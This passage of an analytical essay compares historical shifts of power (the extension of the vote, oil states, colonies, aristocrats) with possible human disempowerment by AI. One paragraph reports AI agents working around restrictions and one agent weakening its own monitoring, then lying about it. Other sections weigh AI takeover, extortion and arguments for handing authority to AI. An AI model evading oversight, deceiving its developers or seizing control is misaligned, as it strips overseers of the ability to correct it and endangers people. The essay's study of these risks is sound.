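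Acemoglu and Robinson think promises of future payments failed because the poor knew that the powerful would have less reason to pay once the threat of revolt had passed. In a year of hunger or defeat in war, the poor may be able to overthrow the government, but a year later they may not. The vote gives them a say over taxes in the quiet years as well.

Suppose the elite can afford to pay the poor 10 a year, the poor value a payment 10 percent less for each year they wait, and a revolt would be worth 50 to the poor.

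- If they have the vote, they receive 10 every year, which is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.
- If they have only a promise, they receive 10 now and later payments only in years when they could revolt again. If that is one year in ten, the promise is worth 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19.

The promise is worth less to the poor than a revolt, so it does not prevent one, but giving them the vote does. If the poor could revolt in seven years out of ten, however, the promise would be worth 10 + 0.7 × 90 = 73, and the elite could prevent a revolt without sharing power. Workers who pose a constant threat may therefore get benefits without real political power.

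Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party in the late nineteenth century. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced a welfare state, but full democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat brought the country close to revolution.

The British prime minister Earl Grey openly stated his motive for the first extension of the vote, telling Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In the quieter 1850s, Lord John Russell proposed further reform several times without success. A sharp economic downturn followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The next year Parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

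The new voters seem to have gained a good deal. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the wealthy paid a growing share. The proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. However, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found that democracy does not always reduce after-tax inequality.

Elites may have extended the vote because Enlightenment ideas persuaded them that excluding most people was unjust, rather than because they feared revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that educated Europeans had read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany became democracies about a century later, when they faced unrest. Politicians may instead have hoped that new voters would reward them. But the Conservatives, who passed Britain's 1867 reform, added far more voters in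 the towns than in the countryside, where their support lay, and lost the next election.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers another explanation in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies, so others had to copy them or fall behind.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If elites gave way out of fear, automated police could remove that fear. If they gave way because they had to compete with freer countries, AI could remove that reason too, because a country would no longer need educated citizens to be rich or strong. If they came to believe that people deserved a say, that belief could last even after elites no longer needed those people.

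Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence that fear of revolution led elites to extend the vote is good but incomplete. Britain had serious unrest from 1811 onwards, and soldiers killed protesters at Manchester in 1819, but Parliament did not pass the Reform Act until 1832. Fear may have been necessary for reform in Britain, but it was not enough to bring it about quickly.

### What oil states did with people they did not need

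Countries whose governments live on oil money give some idea of what happens when rulers do not depend on their people's work. A small workforce can extract the oil, and foreign buyers pay for it. Political scientists call these countries rentier states.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

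Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised rebellion aimed at replacing the regime, and they used hospitals and schools to win over its potential supporters. To test the idea, Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that had faced such a movement with those that had not. Fifteen years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states. The evidence on primary schools was mixed.

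Separatist movements did not have this effect, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own state. Eibl and Hertog also expect brief protests to have little effect, since rulers can wait for them to end. In countries without oil, rebellion did not lead to better welfare either, because those governments had to choose between paying soldiers and paying teachers, while governments with oil money could pay both.

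Oil money also let rulers be generous without sharing power. British elites who feared revolt eventually extended the vote, whereas Oman's sultan provided services and kept control of the government. AI could make a ruling group richer than any sultan, so a group that feared its people might also pay them without giving them a say in government.

Such payments are less secure than rights. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes how Gulf governments have been introducing new taxes and cutting subsidies that supported citizens for generations. Welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them provokes organised opposition, but this protects people only while rulers have reason to fear that opposition.

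Unlike Oman and Equatorial Guinea, Norway was already a democracy when its oil money arrived. It also had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Norwegians now have one of the highest standards of living in the world, and the state has saved much of its oil income in a publicly owned fund.

Norway is not the only exception. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) studied 12 countries with large increases in oil wealth. They estimated how democratic each country would have been without the oil by combining data from several similar countries that had no such increase. In most cases, oil made the country less democratic in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that were already highly democratic.

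Democracies with oil, such as Norway, are the best historical evidence that political rights can survive when a government gains a source of income that does not depend on its people. But they are a weak guide to AI because they still needed their citizens for almost everything else. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, so most of the rest has to come from people and businesses outside the industry. It also relies on Norwegian teachers, soldiers and tax collectors, who could refuse to work.

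Oil wealth may also make people's lives more comfortable while reducing their political power. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that in countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950, incomes and education rose and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions became weaker. This combination is what relative disempowerment would look like at an early stage.

### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted workers

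A ruler funded by oil can ignore people without gaining anything from their removal, but many colonists did gain from it. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies where the colonisers wanted the labour of the people already living there from settler colonies, where they mainly wanted the land. A mine owner who needs local workers loses money if they leave or die, while a settler who wants their land can profit.

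Wolfe found both patterns in the United States. Slaveholders gained a worker with every child born into slavery, and American law and custom came to treat people with even slight African ancestry as Black. Native Americans had claims to land that settlers wanted, so officials often used ancestry rules that reduced the number of people who counted as Native.

The Cherokee, whose territory lay partly in Georgia, tried to protect themselves by adopting institutions that Americans respected. By 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many ran farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Six years later, the federal government sent soldiers to expel them anyway, and thousands died. The Cherokee had no votes in American elections, and the government did not need their work.

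Slavery is a strong counterexample to the idea that people are safe as long as someone needs them. Wolfe's comparison might suggest this idea, and Duvenaud says something similar in the interview with Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Slaveholders depended completely on enslaved workers and used whips, chains and armed patrols to stop them from withholding their labour. This need gave slaveholders a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them decently. European workers won concessions because rulers needed them and because they could refuse to work.

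The owners of AI would at first resemble the oil ruler more than the settler. Supporting people who contribute nothing would cost the owners money, but they would gain little by removing those people. That could change if people occupied land or used electricity that the owners wanted for data centres. Duvenaud expects serious competition for such resources only after the machine economy has doubled many times.

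Another difference favours people today. The settlers regarded the Cherokee as a foreign nation, whereas most people who might lose their work to AI are citizens of the same countries as the owners and can vote in the same elections.

### Why the "intelligence curse" could be worse than oil

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries with valuable resources to have worse governments, and sometimes poorer people, than countries without them. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could have the same effect everywhere. Governments now build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and firms offer good salaries because they need skilled staff. If AI produced the income, both would lose these reasons to invest in people.

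If the powerful no longer needed most people, even jobs that customers want a person to do would be at risk. Most parents might prefer a human teacher, but a government that had no use for educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages could not pay for them either.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They would treat a shift towards that level of dependence, with AI companies in place of oil, as a sign that the curse had begun. But their own figures show that this measure is unreliable by itself. Resources provide about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the five poorest countries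 in the world.

They expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's, mainly because a ruler with oil still needs people to run the country. Soldiers guard the palace, and officials collect customs duties and pay the soldiers. If these people refuse orders, the ruler can fall. AI and robots could eventually replace them too. In the earlier calculation, an elite that no longer needs most people's work but still needs human soldiers will concede 18. Oil states are close to this case, and none has ever been in the one where the elite would concede only 1.2.

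Oil also runs out. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries before it does, and has given women more freedom at the same time. Drago and Laine think the two are connected. A government that got its revenue from AI would have no such reason to prepare for a future in which it needed its people again.

Oman's example gives them little comfort. They point out that a regime that pays people out of fear has no other reason to care about them and could return to repression. It might also stop being afraid, because AI could help the police identify almost every serious opponent, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

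The last objection is the most serious, because fear produced welfare in Oman. It is also a forecast about technology that no government fully has yet. Armies still consist of people, and rebels could use AI and drones too. If the technology helped both sides equally, the chance of a successful revolt might not fall as far as 2 percent.

### Do elites act only from need?

Conscience plays little part in the leverage calculation or the intelligence curse, but some concessions are hard to explain without it. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute votes for British women mostly to changing attitudes. Campaigners cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they could not have overthrown the state. Governments also support severely disabled people who will never work or fight, although their relatives can vote and protest on their behalf.

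However, Acemoglu and Robinson add that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor. An elite may be more willing to follow its conscience when doing so costs little. If AI made its owners enormously rich, giving everyone food, housing and medical care could cost them a very small part of their income, and modest goodwill might be enough. Giving everyone a real say in how to use the rest would require them to give up far more. Norms therefore protect better against absolute disempowerment than relative disempowerment.

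Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives, but think incentives win in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that values changed with how societies got their food and energy. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical, and industrial ones gave people more freedom because they benefited from educated workers and wealthy consumers.

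They also cite McInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition limits which forms of government states can choose, because a state much weaker than its rivals may not survive. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that did not. This pressure would be strongest between rivals of similar strength. A country with a large lead or reliable allies could still be generous, and so could rivals that agreed to similar taxes.

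Morris's evidence covers changes that took centuries or millennia, so it shows little about how long today's norms would last if the need for people disappeared within a few decades. The generation in charge would have grown up believing that governments exist to serve their citizens, but its grandchildren might not.

### Would votes survive without other leverage?

Unlike the weavers of 1820, most adults in democracies already have the vote, so they only have to keep it rather than win it from AI's owners.

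Acemoglu and Robinson's model is no evidence that people the powerful no longer need will keep the vote, because it assumes that an elite cannot take votes back. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. Yet it happened in France, which gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848. A law in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 the president, Louis Napoleon, seized power in a coup. There were many later cases in Latin America, where armies took power specifically to reduce redistribution, as Acemoglu and Robinson note in *A Theory of Political Transitions*.

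Rulers can also let people keep the vote but make it less useful. After 1870 every German man over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy. In the countryside, landlords controlled how people voted.

Elections remove governments because other people act on the result. A president who loses but refuses to leave needs soldiers to guard the building, officials to issue orders and tax collectors to bring in money. If enough of them refuse, the president has to go. If AI systems did these jobs, the outcome could depend on whose instructions they followed. A coup might be easy if they followed the president's, but harder than it is now if they followed the courts'. Design and law could therefore preserve some of the protection that officials' ability to refuse now provides.

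Duvenaud expects pressure on civil liberties even without a coup. People without jobs could not strike, but they could still protest and would have much more time to do it. Governments tolerate protests today partly because most people have to go to work. Duvenaud thinks a state would have to restrict protest or collapse if 30 or 40 percent of the population could block roads every day. A government would also lose less by imposing restrictions, because it would no longer need people to move around freely and do business.

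Wiblin points out a tension in this argument, since people who could bring down a state would still be powerful. Duvenaud agrees but says this power is why governments would act against them. The outcome would then depend on whether the government could suppress the protests before it had to give in, which again depends largely on who staffs the police.

People might also become less willing to defend one another's rights. When most people earn their own living, a neighbour's success usually doesn't make them poorer. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed fund, a neighbour who campaigned well could get a larger share and leave less for everyone else. Duvenaud acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive, because people could also campaign together for a larger fund.

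### Does it help to bargain early?

If people's leverage is going to fall, they will probably get more by bargaining before it does. But they would also need the agreement to last, and the elite's promises have the same weakness that Acemoglu and Robinson identified in those of nineteenth-century elites. An elite that makes concessions when strikes and revolt are real dangers will want to withdraw the concessions once those dangers have passed.

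The vote solved this problem only because the poor expected to keep it. In the earlier example, having the vote was worth 100 to them and a revolt was worth 50. If they had a 20 percent chance each year of losing the vote for good, it would be worth only about 36 and would no longer prevent a revolt. An elite that wanted peace during the move to AI would therefore have its own reasons to make people's rights hard to take away.

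Past bargains lasted better when they gave people something hard to take back. After the communist victory in China, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared uprisings in their own villages. South Korea's 1949 land reform redistributed half of the country's farmland, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its own between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson note that both countries stayed relatively equal afterwards. But neither became a democracy until decades later, and Acemoglu and Robinson think the reforms may have been part of the reason, because people with land had less cause to rebel.

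In 1840, when Māori greatly outnumbered British settlers in New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi promised Māori possession of their lands. By the 1860s the settlers were the majority, and after a series of wars the colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land. The treaty did not prevent this, but more than a century later it became the legal basis on which Māori tribes won compensation, because New Zealand still had courts and a parliament that could be persuaded to honour it.

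It is hard to tell how much timing mattered in these cases, because groups that bargained early were often stronger to begin with and might have done well later too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, but it was also peaceful and had a capable civil service. The cases do suggest that an early agreement is worth much more if some institution can still enforce it later.

People may act before they lose their leverage. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives. Workers who expected to lose their bargaining power within ten years would have good reason to strike now, and owners who expected to stop needing them by then would have good reason to stall.

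Most employers, armies and tax offices still depend on people, so people still have most of the leverage that comes from being needed. Those whom AI cannot yet replace have the most, but they may feel the least urgency about using it. Gains won with this leverage can outlast it. South Korean farmers, for example, got land while their government feared them, and they still owned it after the fear had passed.

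## What changes if the dominant actors are not human?

Past elites showed restraint partly because they needed other people and partly because they had things in common with them. A landlord and a tenant caught the same diseases, spoke the same language and rarely outlived each other by more than a few decades. If AI systems came to control most resources and decisions, they would have much less in common with people than past elites did.

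### What winners and losers had in common

Disease gave the rich a reason to look after the poor. Smallpox spread from slums to palaces and killed Louis XV of France in 1774. In 1840 Parliament offered free vaccination to the poor of England and Wales.

Rich and poor also shared an environment. In the hot summer of 1858, sewage in the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly bear the rooms facing the river. After years of delay, they passed a law funding new sewers in less than three weeks, and the sewers served poor districts too.

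Human rulers also die. Joseph Stalin's prisoners had no leverage over him, but within weeks of his death in March 1953 his successors ordered the release of more than a million of them.

Law sometimes protected people against owners who did not want to spare them. In 1772 England's Lord Chief Justice freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica, because no English law allowed his owner to send him abroad by force. But American soldiers expelled the Cherokee even after the tribe had won in court.

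A common language let the weak explain themselves to the strong. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in English in 1789, and it helped the campaign that ended Britain's slave trade in 1807.

Kinship had a narrower effect. Thomas Jefferson owned more than 600 people over his lifetime and formally freed seven. All seven were members of the Hemings family, and two were almost certainly his sons.

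People could sympathise with strangers once someone drew attention to them. In 1842 a royal commission published drawings of half-dressed children dragging coal through mine tunnels. That year Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground, even though this deprived mine owners of cheap labour.

Winners and losers had the same bodily needs and lived in the same environment, which protected even people the winners disliked, as long as the harm could spread to the winners. The other restraints depended more on who the losers were and who was paying attention. None of the restraints was reliable, since American slaveholders had nearly all of the underlying traits and conditions in common with the people they enslaved.

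### Whose aims would the AI pursue?

If AI ran most of an economy, it could serve its owners, serve the public or the law, or pursue its own aims. Different restraints would remain in each case.

| | AI that serves its owners | AI that serves the public or the law | AI with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | The owners have them | AI protects them if trained to | None |
| Livable environment | The owners need one, at least for themselves | AI protects it if the law does | Needs electricity and cooling, but not clean air or crops |
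| Mortality | The owners die, but their instructions may not | Officials change, but the AI may stay | No natural lifespan |
| Law | Depends on whether the AI obeys courts | The main protection | Lasts while obeying is worthwhile |
| Language | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Kinship | The owners' relatives only | None with the AI | None |
| Sympathy | The owners' own | Depends on training | Depends on training |

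When AI serves its owners, the dominant actors are still people, but they no longer need workers. Past elites relied on soldiers, bailiffs and clerks, who might have sympathized with the people they were ordered to act against, or even been related to them. If AI carries out the orders, only the owners' own sympathy can protect those people. The owners might also be able to avoid environmental harm by paying for filtered air and private farms, whereas members of Parliament could not escape the smell of the Thames in 1858.

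AI that serves the public has to take its instructions from somebody. According to one reply in a discussion of Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a republic becomes a dictatorship if its government's AI follows the president personally. If the AI instead follows the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving decisions they no longer really make.

If AI has its own aims, language is the only common ground sure to remain between it and people. People would still have an advantage that horses lacked, because they could explain what they wanted and negotiate. Bales argues that the danger depends on how far the AI's aims extend. A system that gives advice on one share trade within the next minute has little reason to control civilisation, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might treat even minor human interference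 as a threat.

### Could trade and law protect people?

Peace between people and AI might not require shared values. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) imagines an AI system of roughly human ability whose only aim is to make paperclips. If it steals or attacks people, they may shut it down, and it will make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and sign contracts, it can buy steel and make paperclips openly.

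The argument also has to cover AI systems too strong for people to punish. Barnett points out that hunter-gatherers could not defend themselves against a modern state but also rarely get in anyone's way. As a group loses power, it becomes easier to harm, but others have less reason to harm it.

People kill wild animals that pose no threat to them, for example by clearing a forest to build a road. Barnett gives three reasons to expect AI to treat people better. People, unlike animals, can negotiate and keep agreements. AI systems might support rules that protect the less capable because newer systems will one day surpass them too, much as young people support protections for the elderly. People might also use technology to improve their abilities and keep up with AI.

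Any one person is already helpless against everybody else combined, but the law protects them, so most people do not live in fear. Barnett expects the law to protect humanity in the same way. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he gives an example of relative disempowerment in which people receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but still live well. If AI made the economy 1,000 times larger, half a percent of it would be five times what all people earn now.

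#### What would people have to sell?

Ian Turner asked Barnett this in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, because they expect machines to outcompete people at almost everything. Barnett thinks AGI could push wages below what people need to live on, and his answer does not rely on people selling their work. He compares people to retirees, who live on savings, investments and government support. People could sell or rent out land, businesses and shares.

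Retirees can live off their assets because other people respect their property rights and courts enforce them. The comparison with retirees therefore depends on who would enforce those rights against AI systems stronger than people. One critic asked whether chimpanzees could ever have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

#### Who would enforce the law?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that law works among people because nearly everyone wants the approval of those they respect. Most people never seriously plan a theft, so police can concentrate on the few who do. Byrnes estimates that about 1 percent of people don't care about social norms. If 99 percent of a population didn't care, the police, judges and tax officials wouldn't either, and nobody could rely on them to enforce the law.

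Barnett thinks people mostly follow norms because cheating tends to fail. Cheating spreads when it works, as it did when students found that ChatGPT could write their essays. Schools can respond by making students write under supervision. But this example also supports Byrnes, because schools have power over their students. Somebody would need similar power over AI systems to change the rules whenever cheating began to work.

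Byrnes gives the example of an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it has 100 and would lose everything if caught, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 200 = 120, more than the 100 it started with. To deter it, the authorities would have to catch such crimes more than half the time. If the crime would multiply its wealth by ten, they would have to catch more than 90 percent.

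#### How good a deal could people get?

Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that war between rational opponents comes from failed bargaining. Fighting is costly, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer. But such a settlement can be very bad for the weaker side:

most people can keep = total − (AI's chance of winning × total − AI's cost of fighting)

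Suppose people and AI systems are dividing resources worth 100. If the AI systems have a 60 percent chance of winning a war and would use up 10 fighting it, they expect 50 from fighting, so people can keep up to 50 in a peaceful deal. If their chance of winning rises to 99 percent and they would use up only 1, people can keep at most 2. Byrnes calls this kind of settlement extortion and adds that the AI systems could demand more once they were stronger.

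Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed. He expects them to get at least a comfortable retirement, though he admits he has not fully defended this view. His view is plausible for goods that AI can make more of, such as medicine and clothing, but less convincing for land and energy.

#### Land and energy

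Competition for land could displace people through property taxes, without any theft. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud notes that people already defend these taxes partly because they push older owners out of houses larger than they need. At a rate of 1 percent, the owner of a $500,000 plot pays $5,000 a year. If data-centre builders raised its value to $20 million, the tax would be $200,000 a year. The owner could sell and live well on the proceeds, but only while there was somewhere cheaper to live.

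Duvenaud suggests that when people and machines eventually compete for resources such as land, an acre that supports one family might instead run millions of artificial minds, and other groups might come to see the family's use of it as selfish.

Wiblin objects that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AI systems could leave it to people while giving up very little. Duvenaud asks who could promise to do that. He compares people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest. Without one, residents at the forest's edge gain by taking a little more land, even if most of the city would prefer to keep the monkeys. Duvenaud therefore thinks a lasting good outcome probably needs strong global coordination, which could itself lock in a bad system. Wiblin suggests that powerful groups might agree to build an AI enforcer that all of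 them could inspect. People would need to get their share written into the agreement while they still had influence.

### Would rights for AI systems make peace more likely?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law traps people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose a legal reform meant to give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

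The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. An attack by people could mean permanently shutting the AI down.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 10 each | People 0, AI 12 |
| People attack | People 12, AI 0 | 3 each |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 12 by attacking and 10 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, people get 3 by attacking too and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 3 each.

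Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, each risking little, and a side that attacked would lose future trade. Suppose this trade is worth 5 to each side. Peace then gives each side 15, more than the 12 it could get by attacking first. In their commentary for LawAI, they point out that companies and countries already have such rights without being human.

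Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by fighting, which gets it 3 rather than 0, so the reform makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. The reform also works only while trade is worth more than 2 to each side. If AI systems could make almost everything more cheaply themselves, trade with people might be worth only 1 to them, and attacking would again be their better option.

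Byrnes compares the idea to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. An AI system that wants property may also want things that no sensible law would allow, and it will still look for ways to get them. Barnett accepts that some systems would do this but thinks most would get more of what they wanted by trading.

Rights might also be worth less to AI systems than they seem. In the discussion of *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that competition among huge numbers of AI copies would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Poor AI systems would be less able to buy power, but they would also have less to lose by breaking the peace.

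The proposal may work best for moderately powerful AI. Bales argues that weak systems could not control people, while very strong ones would gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human anger. Systems in between might try to control people, but they could also gain from trade, and force would be risky because people could retaliate with the help of other AI systems.

Competing AI systems could offer people allies, but they could also trade with one another and need people less. Bales cites research by Martin and colleagues, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one of them.

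### Does it help that people train AI?

Developers can partly choose what an AI system pursues, which gives people an advantage that Lancashire's weavers lacked when the cotton mills were built. Nobody chose the mill owners' values. Weavers could petition an owner or break his machines, but they could not change what he cared about.

Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026, which it uses in training, that generally puts this ahead of Claude's other aims when they conflict. Anthropic explains that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

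The same year, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Some agents acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. One OpenAI agent weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

These incidents are strong evidence that written principles and training do not reliably control behaviour. They are weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own, because an agent may break a rule only to finish its assigned task. Developers can study such failures and retrain the model, but only if they notice the failures and can still correct them. An agent that conceals what it did makes both harder.

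Byrnes sees a problem with Barnett's proposal. If developers could reliably train AI systems not to want to start pandemics, they could also train them not to want property, and rights would be unnecessary for peace. If developers can't do this, rights would not make the systems safe. However, training might succeed only partly, making AI systems averse to mass killing but leaving them with other aims they could pursue through trade.

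Davidson doubts that such a partial success would last. Mostly aligned AI systems could work on making later ones safer, with each improvement building on earlier ones, while badly misaligned systems might sabotage that work. The first systems to do much of this research would therefore matter a great deal.

Training also benefits whoever controls it. A mill owner able to choose his foremen's values might not have made them kind to weavers. A company can train AI to obey the company, and a government can train it to obey the government. Whether training benefits the public therefore depends partly on how much influence the public has over these choices.

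### Should people hand over decisions willingly?

According to Mills, some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the idea terrible.

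Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He says AI should remain subject to democratic processes even where giving it control would be more efficient.

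The distinction is clear for a single car but less so for a whole government. If AI systems draft the budget, forecast its effects and write the summary that the finance minister reads, each system has only completed a task, but the minister may be unable to tell whether the budget is good. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics.

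Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI were well aligned. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI might be better in all these respects. People could then get more of what they want than if they decided for themselves. Davidson compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make important decisions.

Duvenaud partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good future AI would probably make most decisions, provided people would approve of those decisions if asked. But he doubts competition would lead to that future. He expects AI to improve gradually, with powerful people getting the best systems first and using them mostly for their own interests. He thinks the result might be excellent if everyone instead received a wise AI on the same day and asked it what would be best for humanity.

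Competition can then force the unplanned handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For example, if fewer patients die under AI surgeons, a hospital that keeps human surgeons in charge will seem reckless.

Davidson replies that only a few dozen people are in charge of the leading countries and AI companies, and that with honest AI advisers they should see the danger and agree on how to avoid it. Duvenaud points out that people could see the First World War coming and still failed to prevent it. Governments might also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and give citizens versions that would not help them organise against the state. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, it convinced him more than he had expected. In that case, companies sell AI that flatters its users, and few people want to hear warnings.

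Formal authority might not help much by then. One reply to Davidson notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has no real say over them. Another points out that British kings did not lose this power peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II fled the country. The British monarchy therefore shows how authority can become ceremonial, but it is a poor example of people giving up power without noticing.

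Barnett goes further than Davidson and argues that a peaceful loss of human influence could be good even if AI systems had aims of their own. He asks readers to imagine parents who engineer a child to serve them for life and forcibly change its mind if it wants anything else. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks they should feel the same about doing this to an AI system with a sufficiently sophisticated mind.

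Duvenaud replies that people who stayed in control could still choose to share the future with AI. He also doubts that competing AI systems would be free to act on better values. They might create and mistreat AI servants of their own, much as competing human societies have kept slaves.

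## Would owning capital protect people better than it protected landed aristocrats?

Comparing people to retirees assumes they will own enough to live on. If AI systems do the work, most income will go to whoever owns the computers, robots and companies, so one proposal is for people to own them. A household with enough shares could live on dividends, as a landlord lives on rent.

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when AI replaces labour, or to their heirs. On this view, people without capital need to acquire some early.

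Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that owning shares also gives people more control than receiving money from the government. People who live on government payments can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. Shareholders can vote on a company's decisions, and they still receive dividends if the company moves abroad. Public funds that own shares on everyone's behalf fall in between.

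Landed aristocrats lived off their property for centuries. In 1870 Britain's landed class, about 7,000 men and their families, owned about 75 percent of the land in England and Wales, according to the historian Lawrence Stone's review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* in the London Review of Books. These families also dominated both houses of Parliament and ran the countryside. Today they have almost no power as a class. Duvenaud takes their history as a warning that owners can miss out on a new source of wealth, while Barnett finds it reassuring because many aristocrats stayed rich.

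### Why owning most of the capital was not enough

Barnett quotes the blogger Beren, who argues that living on AI capital would make humanity an aristocracy above a highly productive population of AI systems. The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, yet lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

One reason is that the main forms of capital changed. A family that owned good wheat fields had no special claim on cotton mills or railways, which could grow much faster than a farm. Buying into the new industries could also be difficult. Many mill owners started with a small loan and used their profits to expand, so an earl who wanted to invest in cotton might find that the best firms did not need his money.

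Landowners also failed to capture much of the wealth that others created on their land. A landlord knew how much wheat a field would yield, so he could charge a farmer nearly everything it earned above the farmer's costs. He knew much less about its value as the site of a mill. If a field earned a farmer £100 a year and a mill owner £1,000, the landlord might be satisfied with £150 in rent, leaving the mill owner with £850. Even a landlord who knew what the site was worth to the mill owner would have to compete with his neighbours for the tenant.

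Owners of data centres could make the same mistake if AI systems were allowed to run their own businesses, since those systems might estimate the value of an hour of computing more accurately than the owners could.

Such losses compound. Suppose capital doubles in every period, and people own all of it at first but keep and reinvest only half of what their capital earns. The other half goes to newcomers, who reinvest everything. After ten periods, there is 1,024 times as much capital, and the original owners hold only 5.6 percent of it, but they are 58 times as rich as when they started. If they instead spend half of the earnings they keep, they end up with about 1.4 percent of all capital and nine times their original wealth. They would have severely lost power relative to the newcomers but would still be comfortable.

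The answer depends partly on whether capital owners would lose ground to AI systems or to other people. Finnveden points out that people gained on the aristocracy by earning wages, whereas he expects AI systems' wages to fall to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Barnett replies that freed slaves usually started with almost nothing and still gained some independence through paid work. He also thinks AI systems might earn more than their running costs until they became plentiful. If the law did not let AI systems own anything, the gains would go to other people, such as founders and managers. Most people could still lose their share of the economy, but humanity as a whole would not.

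### Aristocrats lost their power before their money

Stone describes a financial collapse between about 1875 and 1925, when taxes rose and cheap imported grain and meat cut farm incomes. He writes that most small squires were ruined by the 1920s, but he complains that Cannadine's book has almost no statistics on the class as a whole.

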